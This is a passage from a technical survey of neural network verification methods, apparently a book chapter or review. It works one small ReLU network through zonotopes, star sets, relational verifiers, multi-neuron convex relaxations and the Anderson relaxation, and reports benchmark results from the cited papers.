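- f = e1 + 1 + (e3 + e4)/2

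The variable e2 cancels, and the range of f is 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3].

The bound is loose because the zonotope treats e3 and e4 as if they could vary independently, when in the real network the input determines both. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the true values are e3 = |z1| − 1 and e4 = |z2| − 1. Their sum, |z1| + |z2| − 2, is never positive on the diamond, but it can reach 2 in the zonotope. Adding the inequality e3 + e4 ≤ 0 would lower the bound on f to the exact maximum of 2, but the ReLU step cannot derive this inequality because it processes one neuron at a time.

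The lower bound of −1 is looser than the 0 that intervals give, because the parallelogram includes negative outputs. A verifier can compute both ranges and keep the tighter bound on each side, which gives [0, 3].

### How the number of variables grows

Every unstable neuron adds a variable. A network with a 784-pixel input image and four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons can have up to 4,880 variables, counting one per pixel. At each later layer, the verifier has to multiply the weights by a matrix with a column for each variable.

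Verifiers can limit the growth by merging variables, a step called order reduction. The simplest version replaces a group of generators by a box around their combined effect. In the example, one could merge e2, e3 and e4 into two new variables, one for each neuron:

y1 = e1/2 + 1/2 + e5,  y2 = e1/2 + 1/2 + e6.

Merging leaves each neuron's range at [−1, 2]. But e2 moved the two neurons in opposite directions, and merging loses this relationship. The range of f grows from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4], so saving one variable raises the upper bound to the one interval arithmetic gives.

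### Adding constraints, cases and products

Researchers have extended zonotopes in several ways. On the example network, the extensions give these results:

| Set | Values of the variables | Variables needed | Range of f | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | [−1, 1] | 4 | [−1, 3] | Yes |
| Star set, one triangle per ReLU | Linear constraints | 4, with 6 triangle inequalities | [0, 3] | Yes |
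| Polynomial zonotope, quadratic | [−1, 1], with products | 4 | [−0.75, 2.5] | No |
| Hybrid zonotope | Some only −1 or 1 | 10 continuous, 2 binary | [0, 2] | No |

Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and generators, but its variables must satisfy a list of linear constraints. A constrained zonotope keeps each variable in [−1, 1] and adds linear equations. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that applying a linear layer to a star set changes its generators but not its constraints, while fixing which neurons are active adds constraints without changing the generators.

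This allows an exact analysis, in which the verifier splits the set at each unstable neuron into a part with z ≤ 0 and a part with z ≥ 0, preserving every dependency. However, v neurons can produce up to 2^v sets (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, 2022). The approximate analysis keeps a single set. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies it to images, adding a new variable for each pixel at which the exact method might split.

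A star set with the three triangle inequalities on each new variable is another way of writing the linear program from the previous section. It rules out negative outputs, which raises the lower bound on f to 0, but it leaves the upper bound at 3. Finding a range now requires solving a linear program instead of summing absolute values. The verification tool NNV therefore also offers an even looser "relaxed" star set, according to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026).

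The main speed comparison uses ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that exact star sets were on average almost 19 times faster than the exact solver Reluplex, and over 70 times faster than a polyhedra-based method by the same researchers. Approximate star sets were about 118 times faster than Reluplex, and so about six times faster than exact star sets.

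**Hybrid zonotopes** add binary variables, each −1 or 1, to constrained zonotopes. With n binary variables, the set is a union of up to 2^n constrained zonotopes, so it can represent the bend in a ReLU exactly. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci et al., 2023) constructs the graph of the ReLU by intersecting a parallelogram with two shifted copies of itself. One copy gives the flat segment and the other gives the rising segment, and the binary variable selects the copy. Each neuron needs four continuous variables, one binary variable and three constraints.

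The description preserves all dependencies, and its size grows only in proportion to the network. An ACAS Xu network needs 1,200 continuous variables, 300 binary variables and 900 constraints, plus those for the input set. One can reuse the description when the input set changes. The verification problem is still hard, however compact the description. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) points out that it amounts to a mixed-integer program, so the solver still has to do the difficult computation.

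Letting the binary variables take any value between −1 and 1 makes the set convex again. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) claims that, for its own construction, this yields the convex hull of the reachable set. It does not for Ortiz and colleagues' compact construction, where relaxing the binary variables gives each neuron its triangle relaxation. The bound on f in the example is therefore 3, while the convex hull would give 2.

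**Polynomial zonotopes.** Here the generators can have products of variables as coefficients, such as e1²·e2. Kochdumper and colleagues use this to approximate each activation function by a quadratic, and they enclose the remaining error with a new independent variable. For an unstable ReLU, they choose the parabola that touches zero at z = l and equals u at z = u. On [−2, 2] this is (z + 2)²/8, which exceeds the ReLU by at most 1/2 and never falls below it. The error band is half as wide as the parallelogram's. With new error variables e3 and e4, the example becomes

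f = ((x1 + 2)² + x2²)/4 − 1/2 + (e3 + e4)/4.

The maximum is 2.5, at x1 = 1, x2 = ±1 and e3 = e4 = 1. This is lower than the single-neuron barrier of 3, which does not apply here because the region between two parabolas is not convex. The bound is still slightly too loose to prove that f is below 2.5. The example is also a favorable case for the method, since Kochdumper and colleagues say their formula is very precise when l and u are about equally far from zero and less accurate when one is much farther.

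The product terms preserve nonlinear dependencies, but their number grows quickly. Squaring an expression with 100 terms can produce 5,050 products, so deep networks need order reduction after each layer. Computing an exact range is also harder because it involves maximising a polynomial.

For smooth activation functions, the choice of polynomial can greatly affect the width of the enclosure. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares two degree-10 polynomials for the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. A Taylor polynomial, which matches the function's derivatives at the centre, gave an enclosure 3 × 10^7 times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial, which approximates the function over the whole interval, gave an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Xie and Alanwar chose this function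 because its Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| < 0.2. If a system involves only polynomials, it needs neither approximation, and the two methods give identical results.

### Differences between two runs

The robustness properties so far concern a single run of a network. Other properties compare runs on different inputs, and a verifier can lose the dependency between those runs. Suppose one input to a ReLU is in [−1, 1] and a second is within 0.1 of it. Separate intervals put the outputs in [0, 1] and [0, 1.1], which allows them to differ by as much as 1.1. But a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs can differ by at most 0.1.

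Ordinary zonotopes do not solve this, even if both runs share the input variables, because each run introduces its own error variables at the ReLUs. For example, two copies of the example network produce identical outputs when given the same input. Subtracting one zonotope for f from the other cancels e1 but leaves four independent error variables with coefficients of 1/2, so the computed range of the difference is [−2, 2].

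A differential zonotope avoids the subtraction by tracking the difference Δ between the two runs directly. The verifier keeps it alongside a zonotope for each run and updates it at every layer. If both runs use the same network, a linear layer turns Δ into WΔ, and the bias cancels. At a ReLU, the new difference is Δ when both runs are active, 0 when both are inactive, and between 0 and Δ when only one is active. A difference of zero therefore stays zero, and in the earlier example a difference of at most 0.1 stays at most 0.1. Teuber and colleagues developed the method in 2025 to check whether two slightly different networks agree on the same inputs.

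Athavale and colleagues adapted it to one network with two different inputs. The difficulty was to describe all pairs of inputs x and x′ in [l, u] that differ by at most ε:

- Using the same variable for both makes them equal, so the verifier misses the pairs it is supposed to check and may certify a false property.
- Using unrelated variables lets them differ by the full width of the interval.
- Giving x′ an extra variable of size ε covers every pair, but also lets x′ leave the interval.

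Their solution gives both inputs one large shared variable and a small variable each. For [−1, 1] and ε = 0.1,

x = 0.95·e0 + 0.05·e1,  x′ = 0.95·e0 + 0.05·e2.

The difference is 0.05·(e1 − e2), which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. A proof checked with the proof assistant Isabelle shows that this encoding includes every allowed pair and no others.

They use it to verify global robustness, which concerns all pairs of nearby inputs in a region instead of the neighbourhood of one test input. The inputs in every pair can't share a label if the region contains a decision boundary, since inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close. An earlier definition requires the same label only if the network's confidence in the first input's label exceeds a threshold τ. The 2026 paper adds a symmetric version, which requires it only if the confidences for both inputs exceed τ. Their tool, TwoSafe, solves linear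 programs for pairs of output classes. If these are inconclusive, it splits the range of one of the variables, because splitting the input region itself could miss pairs with one input on each side of the split.

Previous verifiers for this property had handled at most 15 ReLU neurons. TwoSafe verified a network with 500 neurons that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings. With ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6, it proved the original property in 1.40 seconds. At ε = 0.01, it could prove the original property only for τ = 0.99, but it proved the symmetric one for τ = 0.9 and found a real violation at τ = 0.6. The network's training included a form of regularisation that tends to help verification.

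An ACAS Xu network took much longer. Even on a restricted part of its input space, checking the original property took 6,742 seconds at τ = 0.7, and TwoSafe reached its two-hour limit at τ = 0.6. It is also unclear what the ACAS Xu proofs guarantee, because the property holds trivially if the network never reaches the required confidence in that region. ACAS Xu was the only benchmark for which the team's quick check found no input that reached the required confidence.

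### One perturbation applied to many inputs

An attacker may want a single perturbation that works on many images, called a universal adversarial perturbation. Two images can each have a harmful perturbation without having one in common. Even an exact verifier must report both as vulnerable if it checks them separately.

*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) introduces RACoon, which combines linear bounds from several runs of a network. Suppose the same perturbation δ in [−1, 1] is applied to a single pixel in two images, and the right class outscores the wrong class by at least 0.5 + δ on one image and 0.5 − δ on the other. Each bound can fall to −0.5, so neither image is provably safe by itself. But the average of the two bounds is always 0.5, so no δ can fool the network on both.

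In general, let image i have a lower bound ai + Li·δ on its margin, and let the weights λi be nonnegative and add up to 1. If every entry of δ lies in [−ε, ε], the weighted average of the margins is at least

Σi λi·ai − ε·Σj |Σi λi·Li[j]|,

where j runs over the pixels. If this number is at least zero, every perturbation leaves at least one of the images correctly classified. The absolute value comes after the sum over images, so opposite effects of the same pixel can cancel. RACoon uses gradient descent to tune the weights together with the slopes of the lower ReLU lines in all the runs. It does this for selected groups of images and then uses a mixed-integer program to bound how many images one perturbation can fool.

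Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with a method by Zeng and colleagues, which requires the perturbation to be the same in every run but computes each run's linear bounds separately. They averaged the guaranteed accuracy over ten random sets of 20 MNIST or 10 CIFAR-10 images. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bounds, at ε = 6/255, RACoon guaranteed 39%, while both Zeng and colleagues' method and fully separate verification guaranteed 17%. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, at ε = 1/255, the gain over Zeng and colleagues' method was smaller, from 55% to 58%. RACoon took longer, but less than 12 seconds per set in these tests.

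RACoon does not split ReLUs into cases. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, later in 2024) adds splitting in two ways. "Strong bounding" splits neurons across several runs together and computes the joint bound for each case. "Strong branching" takes the coefficients Li from RACoon and splits each run separately to improve the constants ai, which lets it explore more cases per run. RABBit then combines the results in a mixed-integer program.

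The experiments used sets of 50 images and included verifiers that split cases but treat each image separately. These often beat RACoon. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, at ε = 0.07, RACoon guaranteed 60.6%, the best separate verifier 84.2% and RABBit 84.8%, so almost all of RABBit's advantage over RACoon on this network came from case splitting. The dependency between runs mattered more on a CIFAR-10 network with certified training, at ε = 5/255, where the corresponding figures were 51.6%, 55.0% and 59.8%. Across the nine networks in the main comparison, RABBit beat the best existing verifier by 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points.

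## Constraints over groups of neurons

RACoon and RABBit recover dependencies between runs of a network, but their linear bounds still treat each ReLU within a run separately. A verifier can recover dependencies between neurons in the same layer by adding multi-neuron constraints, which are linear inequalities over the inputs and outputs of several neurons. In the example network, one such inequality lowers the upper bound on f from 3 to the exact maximum of 2, which proves that f stays below 2.5. The main obstacle in larger networks is the amount of computation required. The work per group can grow exponentially with the size of the group, and a layer with 200 unstable neurons contains more than 1.3 million groups of three.

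### Relaxing k neurons jointly

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced a method called k-ReLU. It works as follows:

1. Choose k unstable neurons in the same layer.
2. Compute an upper bound on every combination a1·z1 + … + ak·zk in which each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one is not 0. This gives 3^k − 1 inequalities, which together describe a polyhedron of possible pre-activations. A pair of neurons has eight inequalities: four for the ends of the two intervals, and four that limit z1 + z2, z1 − z2 and their negatives.
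3. Split the polyhedron into 2^k parts according to the signs of the pre-activations.
4. Apply the ReLU in each part. This step is exact, because every ReLU in the group is linear there.
5. Compute the convex hull of all the parts in the 2k-dimensional space of inputs and outputs.
6. Add the inequalities that describe this hull to the linear program for the network.

In the example network, z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, so back-substitution bounds both expressions within [−2, 2]. The polyhedron in step 2 is therefore exactly the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. A ReLU satisfies 2·ReLU(z) − z = |z|, so every point in the four parts satisfies

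2·y1 + 2·y2 − z1 − z2 = |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2.

The left-hand side is linear, so the inequality also holds on the convex hull. It gives y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1 + x1 ≤ 2. This is the condition e3 + e4 ≤ 0 that the zonotope lacked.

The verifier can reuse the inequality for other outputs. Singh and colleagues use the same two neurons in their example, but with the output y1 + 2·y2. Triangles alone bound this output by 5. Adding half of the new inequality to the upper side of the triangle for y2 gives a bound of 4, which is exact.

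The improvement depends entirely on the joint limits in step 2. If the verifier used only the two intervals, the polyhedron would be the square, and each neuron's input could take any value in its interval regardless of the other's. The set of possible inputs and outputs would then be the product of two separate ReLU graphs. The convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls, which here are two triangles, so computing the joint hull would add no new inequality and the bound on f would stay at 3.

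At the other extreme, when two neurons have the same pre-activation, the polyhedron shrinks to a diagonal line and the hull forces their outputs to be equal. The hull therefore gives the exact value 0 for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), whereas separate triangle relaxations of the two neurons on [−1, 1] allow any value from −1/2 to 1/2.

Most pairs fall in between. In deep layers, the verifier also must compute the joint limits from bounds that are already loose. The ideal polyhedron would be the exact projection of everything known about the earlier layers onto the k pre-activations, but Singh and colleagues found that this requires too much computation.

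### What joint relaxation certified

Singh and colleagues combined k-ReLU with DeepPoly in a verifier called kPoly. They compared it with DeepPoly alone and with RefineZono, which tightens zonotope bounds using solvers. For each network, they tested the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 of the test set. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per image for six of their nine networks.

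| Network | Training | ε | Correct | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | Ordinary | 0.026 | 960 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | Ordinary | 0.015 | 950 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.12 | 980 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | Certified | 0.3 | 929 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) |
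| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | Adversarial | 2/255 | 631 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Certified | 8/255 | 290 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) |

kPoly verified roughly two to three times as many images as DeepPoly on the normally trained networks, but took hundreds of times longer on most of them. On the residual network, which has more than 100,000 neurons, it verified only two more images than DeepPoly. Certified training had already made that network easy to bound with single-neuron relaxations.

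Some of kPoly's gain on the fully connected networks comes from recomputing the neurons' intervals with linear programs and encoding some ReLUs exactly with integer variables. A smaller experiment on the small convolutional MNIST network better isolates the effect of joint hulls. Of the first 100 images, kPoly verified 20 when it relaxed each neuron separately, which took 9 seconds per image, and 35 when it relaxed groups.

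The team also measured the box of possible outputs for the network with nine layers of 200 neurons. Its volume was about 4.5 × 10^14 when neurons were treated separately, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The volumes differ so much partly because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit's logit. Compared with treating neurons separately, the range of each logit was on average about 5 times narrower with pairs and 8 times narrower with groups of three.

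### Approximating the hull

The tightest relaxation of a layer would treat all n of its ReLUs jointly and require computing the convex hull of up to 2^n parts. Even for a small group of k neurons, the verifier must compute the hull of 2^k polyhedra in 2k dimensions, and an exact algorithm takes time exponential in k in the worst case. kPoly therefore computes exact hulls only for groups of two or three. For a group of five, it computes the hull for each of the ten triples and uses all their inequalities together. This relaxation is looser than the exact hull for all five neurons but tighter than the relaxation from a single triple.

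PRIMA (Müller et al., 2022) replaces the single large hull computation with a series of smaller ones. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (Tang, Zheng and Liu, 2023) describes PRIMA's procedure as a binary tree. The verifier splits the polyhedron at zero along each of the k pre-activations in turn, which gives 2^k pieces. On each piece, it bounds the activation function above and below with linear functions, which are exact for the ReLU. It then works back up the tree, and at each level it adds one output variable and joins neighbouring pieces in pairs by taking their convex hull.

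For the diamond in the example, the procedure goes like this:

- **Split.** Cutting at z2 = 0 and then at z1 = 0 gives four triangular pieces.
- **Lift to y1.** Joining the two pieces with z2 ≥ 0 gives 2·y1 − z1 ≤ 2 − z2. Joining the two pieces with z2 ≤ 0 gives 2·y1 − z1 ≤ 2 + z2.
- **Lift to y2.** The upper half has y2 = z2 and the lower half has y2 = 0. Substituting these turns both inequalities into 2·y1 + 2·y2 − z1 − z2 ≤ 2, so the inequality remains valid when the halves are joined.

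The procedure recovers the exact hull in this case. For larger groups, PRIMA saves more time by approximating each intermediate hull with a polynomial-time algorithm. The approximation contains the true hull, so the resulting constraints are sound. Later algorithms for approximating such hulls include WraLU and WraAct.

### Choosing the groups

Computing hulls faster lets a verifier process more groups, but it still has to choose which ones. kPoly sorts the neurons of a layer by the area of their triangles, so that neurons with a lot of slack end up together. It then divides them into blocks and forms groups only within a block. With blocks of five, a layer of 200 unstable neurons has 40 blocks and 400 triples, out of a possible 1,313,400. PRIMA uses much larger blocks, which Tang and colleagues credit with a significant gain in precision.

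Sorting neurons by area may not matter much. When Singh and colleagues grouped the neurons at random in their experiment on 100 images, kPoly computed worse bounds but verified 34 images, compared with 35 with sorting.

Some groups contribute nothing because other groups already imply their constraints. Tang and colleagues give an example with three neurons and all three pairs. The diagonal limits do not cut the corner off any of the boxes, so the hull of each pair is just the triangles of its two neurons. Any two pairs already include the triangles of all three neurons, so the third pair is redundant.

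Their tool, FaGMR, is designed to avoid such groups without computing their hulls. For each neuron, it estimates lower and upper bounds on the hull volume of every group containing that neuron. It keeps groups whose upper bound is very small and discards those whose lower bound is very large, on the reasoning that a large hull is more likely to be redundant. Volume is an imperfect guide, since a hull can also be small because its neurons have narrow intervals.

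On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FaGMR took on average 11.2% less time than PRIMA and proved at least as many properties. It took 43.1% less time than α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with case splitting, and proved 46.7% more properties. FaGMR uses PRIMA's hull algorithm, so the 11.2% reduction is the better measure of how much time its group selection saves.

### Constraints for a few selected neurons

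A more drastic way to save time is to build joint constraints for only two or three neurons in the whole network. Shmuel and Katz (2026) propose this in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, choosing the neurons by their effect on the network's output instead of the size of their own relaxations. The idea comes from branch-and-bound, where verifiers already have rules for finding neurons with overly loose relaxations to split into cases.

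The method computes linear bounds on the output separately for each phase of an unstable neuron (active and inactive, for a ReLU). It scores the neuron by how widely these bounds range. It then picks the layer with the highest total score and takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons from it.

The method does not compute a hull. It fixes the left-hand sides of the constraints in advance and searches only for the right-hand sides. For ReLUs, each constraint has the form

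Σ si·(yi − wi·zi) ≤ t,

where each si is −1, 0 or 1 and wi is the slope of the neuron's upper or lower line. With one set of slopes, there are 4 such constraints for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, which is why Shmuel and Katz stop at three. The verifier first computes a valid t by optimising over the existing relaxation. It then repeats the calculation for each combination of phases and keeps the loosest result, since t has to be valid in every case.

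In the example network, both upper lines have slope 1/2, so one of the constraints is (y1 − z1/2) + (y2 − z2/2) ≤ t. Bounding each bracket separately by its triangle gives t = 2. Considering the cases gives a tighter bound. When both neurons are active, the left-hand side equals (z1 + z2)/2 = x1, and in the other three cases it equals x2, −x2 or −x1. None of these four values can exceed 1, so the verifier can use t = 1, which gives the same inequality as k-ReLU.

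Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, an existing verifier that splits neurons into cases. Marabou runs it once at the start and then uses ordinary DeepPoly bounds after each split. They compared this with using only DeepPoly and with building constraints for groups of neighbouring neurons throughout the network. The properties required each output to change by at most a fixed amount. A query counted as solved if Marabou proved the property or found a counterexample within 235 minutes. The times are averages over solved queries.

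| Activation functions and size | Queries | DeepPoly only | A few neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
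| LeakyReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |

LeakyReLU is a variant of the ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. In total, constraints on a few neurons solved 301 of 344 queries, compared with 202 for DeepPoly and 94 for constraints on nearly all neurons. Most of the gain over DeepPoly comes from the network with eight layers of 100 neurons. On the network with products and softmax, constraints on nearly all neurons solved every query, so the additional constraints can be worth computing if the verifier has time.

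The evidence is still narrow. All six networks are small MNIST classifiers, and for four of them, all the queries concern a single image. Shmuel and Katz wrote the "nearly all neurons" version themselves, so their results do not show how the method compares with PRIMA or kPoly.

### What joint relaxation can bound exactly

If a verifier had enough compute to treat all neurons in a layer jointly, its bounds would be exact for any ReLU network with one hidden layer. The relaxation would then be the convex hull of all the values the network computes before its linear output, so maximising the output over it would lose no precision. Baader and colleagues conclude that such networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function of one input with exact bounds. The triangle relaxation allows this only for a smaller class of functions.

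k-ReLU does no better than the triangle relaxation on the two-input network y + ReLU(x − y), which computes max(x, y) on the unit square. The network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with, whatever the value of k. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, a retitled version of their 2024 paper, Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that a broader kind of joint constraint solves the problem by relating the unstable neuron c = ReLU(x − y) to y, the stable value in the same layer. If x ≥ y, then c = x − y ≤ 1 − y. Otherwise, c = 0 ≤ 1 − y. So c ≤ 1 − y always holds, and the output y + c is at most 1. Taking the maximum of two numbers at a time extends this to any number of inputs.

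With more than one hidden layer, even the strongest relaxation that works layer by layer can fail. This relaxation computes the exact convex hull of each complete layer, given the convex set that it has already computed for that layer's inputs. Mao and colleagues prove that it is incomplete with a construction that needs only one input. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

u1 = ReLU(x + 1),  u2 = ReLU(x),  g = 2·|u1 − 1| + 2·|u2 − 1/2|,

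where a second hidden layer computes the absolute values with two ReLUs each. As x increases from −1 to 1, the point (u1, u2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another to (2, 1). On this path, g never falls below 1. But any convex set that contains both ends of the path also contains their midpoint, (1, 1/2), where g is 0. The relaxation passes this convex set to the second layer, so its lower bound on g cannot be above 0. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

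Constraints that span several layers could rule out this midpoint, but only a hull over all layers at once is always exact. Suppose a verifier computes the exact hull of every block of r consecutive layers. If the two parts of the network are separated by enough layers that only pass values on, no block reaches from the first part to the second, and the same error returns. This holds even if r grows with the depth of the network, as long as r stays below some fixed fraction of the layers, such as 99%.

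Mao and colleagues call this a universal convex barrier and extend it to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. They formalised all their proofs in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem shows that bad networks exist for every such relaxation, but it does not show how large the errors are on trained networks.

### Recovering exactness by rewriting or splitting

The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation can still give exact bounds if one rewrites the network. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of an output v. Mao and colleagues append two ReLUs that compute

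m + ReLU(v − m) − ReLU(v − n).

This clips v to the interval [m, n], so it changes nothing on real inputs. The pre-activations of the two ReLUs always differ by n − m, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the two outputs differ by at least 0 and at most n − m. The joint hull keeps this constraint because it is linear in the two neurons together. The final bounds are therefore exactly m and n, even if the earlier bounds on v were loose.

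The construction cannot be used for verification because it requires the answer in advance, but it has theoretical value. It implies that every continuous piecewise linear function on a bounded polyhedron has some ReLU network that joint relaxation bounds exactly, which is not true of single-neuron relaxation. Certified training with joint constraints could therefore in principle produce networks that single-neuron methods cannot bound exactly. According to Mao and colleagues, researchers have used joint constraints to verify networks produced by certified training, but not yet to train them.

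Splitting the input set is more practical. If the verifier divides it into convex pieces whose images stay convex after every layer, the layer hulls add no impossible points and the bounds on each piece are exact. In the example with g, one cut at x = 0 is enough. On each half, (u1, u2) stays on a line segment, so the relaxation no longer contains the midpoint (1, 1/2), and the lower bound rises to the true value of 1.

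Mao and colleagues also compare how many pieces a branch-and-bound verifier needs to get exact bounds when it splits unstable neurons. The worst-case number is never larger with joint relaxation than with single-neuron relaxation, and it can be exponentially smaller. For the maximum of d inputs, joint relaxation gives exact bounds without splitting, while single-neuron relaxation needs 2^(d−1) pieces, or 1,024 for eleven inputs.

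These counts assume that the verifier continues until its bounds are guaranteed to be exact. In the single-neuron case, that means splitting until no unstable neuron remains. A verifier that only has to prove a property can stop once the bound passes the threshold, which often happens much earlier. Each piece also takes longer to bound with joint relaxation, so fewer pieces do not guarantee a shorter running time.

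## Relaxing a neuron together with its inputs

In the example network, a verifier can prove that f stays below 2.5 by using constraints over groups of neurons to link y1 and y2. It can also prove this bound one neuron at a time by relaxing each ReLU and the linear step before it as a single function of the neuron's inputs. Anderson and colleagues introduced this relaxation in 2019 for mixed-integer solvers, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to linear programming and bound propagation. The relaxation can need exponentially many inequalities, but a verifier can find the most useful one in linear time.

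### What the pre-activation leaves out

The first neuron of the example computes y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation depends on the inputs only through their sum, z1. The points (0, 0) and (1, −1) both give z1 = 0, so the triangle allows outputs of up to 1 at both.

A relaxation that uses x1 and x2 separately can tell these points apart. Since (0, 0) is the midpoint of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the outputs are 2 and 0, any convex relaxation has to allow an output of 1 there. But (1, −1) is a corner of the input box and not an average of other points in the box, so the tightest relaxation allows only the true output, 0. Over the whole box, its upper limits are

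y1 ≤ x1 + 1 and y1 ≤ x2 + 1.

The triangle's upper line, (x1 + x2 + 2)/2, is the average of these two limits, so the smaller of them is never above it. For the second neuron, y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), the limits are y2 ≤ x1 + 1 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding one limit for each neuron gives

f = y1 + y2 ≤ (x2 + 1) + (1 − x2) = 2,

which is exact and proves the property. None of these inequalities contains both y1 and y2. The neurons stay linked because both limits refer to the same x2, and raising x2 loosens one limit by as much as it tightens the other.

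The joint relaxation also includes the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which Mao and colleagues used to bound max(x, y) exactly on the unit square.

Group constraints can still be tighter. If the output is f − x1, the true maximum is 1, and the k-ReLU inequality y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + x1 proves this bound. The four limits above allow y1 = y2 = 1 at x1 = x2 = 0, so they only give a bound of 2, the same as the triangle relaxation.

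The joint relaxation's advantage over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds n inputs from [−1, 1], with half of them at 1 and half at −1. The triangle allows an output of n/2, while the joint relaxation allows only the true output, 0. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that gaps proportional to n exist for every n.

### One inequality for each subset of inputs

Consider a neuron y = ReLU(w·x + b) whose inputs each vary in their own interval. Call the end of the interval where wi·xi is smallest the low end of xi, and the other end its high end. Some notation keeps the formula short:

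- ti runs from 0 to 1 as xi moves from its low end to its high end.
- ai is the amount by which this move raises the pre-activation.
- ℓ(I) is the pre-activation when the inputs in a set I are at their low ends and all others are at their high ends.

For an unstable neuron, the tightest convex relaxation has the usual lower limits, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b. Its upper limits are

y ≤ Σ ai·ti + ℓ(I)·th, with the sum over all i in I.

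Each set I and further input h give one such limit if ℓ(I) is at least 0 but adding h to I makes ℓ negative. This means the neuron can still be active when the inputs in I are low, but not when h is low too. In the example, a1 = a2 = 2 and t1 = (x1 + 1)/2. Choosing I = {x1} and h = x2 gives ℓ(I) = −1 + 1 = 0, so the limit is y1 ≤ 2·t1 = x1 + 1. Swapping the two inputs gives y1 ≤ x2 + 1.

The limits are valid if they hold at the corners of the box, because the neuron's output is a convex function of x and the right-hand side is linear. If h is at its high end, the pre-activation is at most ℓ(I) plus the sum, which equals the right-hand side. If h is at its low end, the right-hand side is just the sum, and the pre-activation is less than the sum because ℓ(I ∪ {h}) is negative. The right-hand side is never negative, so it also bounds the output when the output is zero.

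Each pair of I and h corresponds to an edge of the input box along which the neuron switches between active and inactive. A neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d such edges and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs out of d. This maximum is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 1.8 million for twenty.

A verifier could avoid the long list of inequalities by giving each neuron two copies of its inputs, one for the active case and one for the inactive case. But the number of variables would then grow with the square of the number of neurons, according to *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021). Anderson and colleagues' original formulation adds only one variable per neuron, but it has exponentially many inequalities.

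### Finding the most violated inequality

In practice, a verifier starts with the triangle relaxation and adds inequalities as it needs them. It solves the current relaxation, which gives candidate values for x and y, and then checks each neuron as follows:

1. Compute ti for every input with a nonzero weight.
2. Sort the inputs from the smallest ti to the largest.
3. Start with an empty set I and add inputs in this order for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0.
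4. Let h be the first input that would make ℓ(I) negative.
5. Compare y with the resulting upper limit. If y is larger, add the inequality to the relaxation. Otherwise, the candidate satisfies all the upper limits for this neuron.

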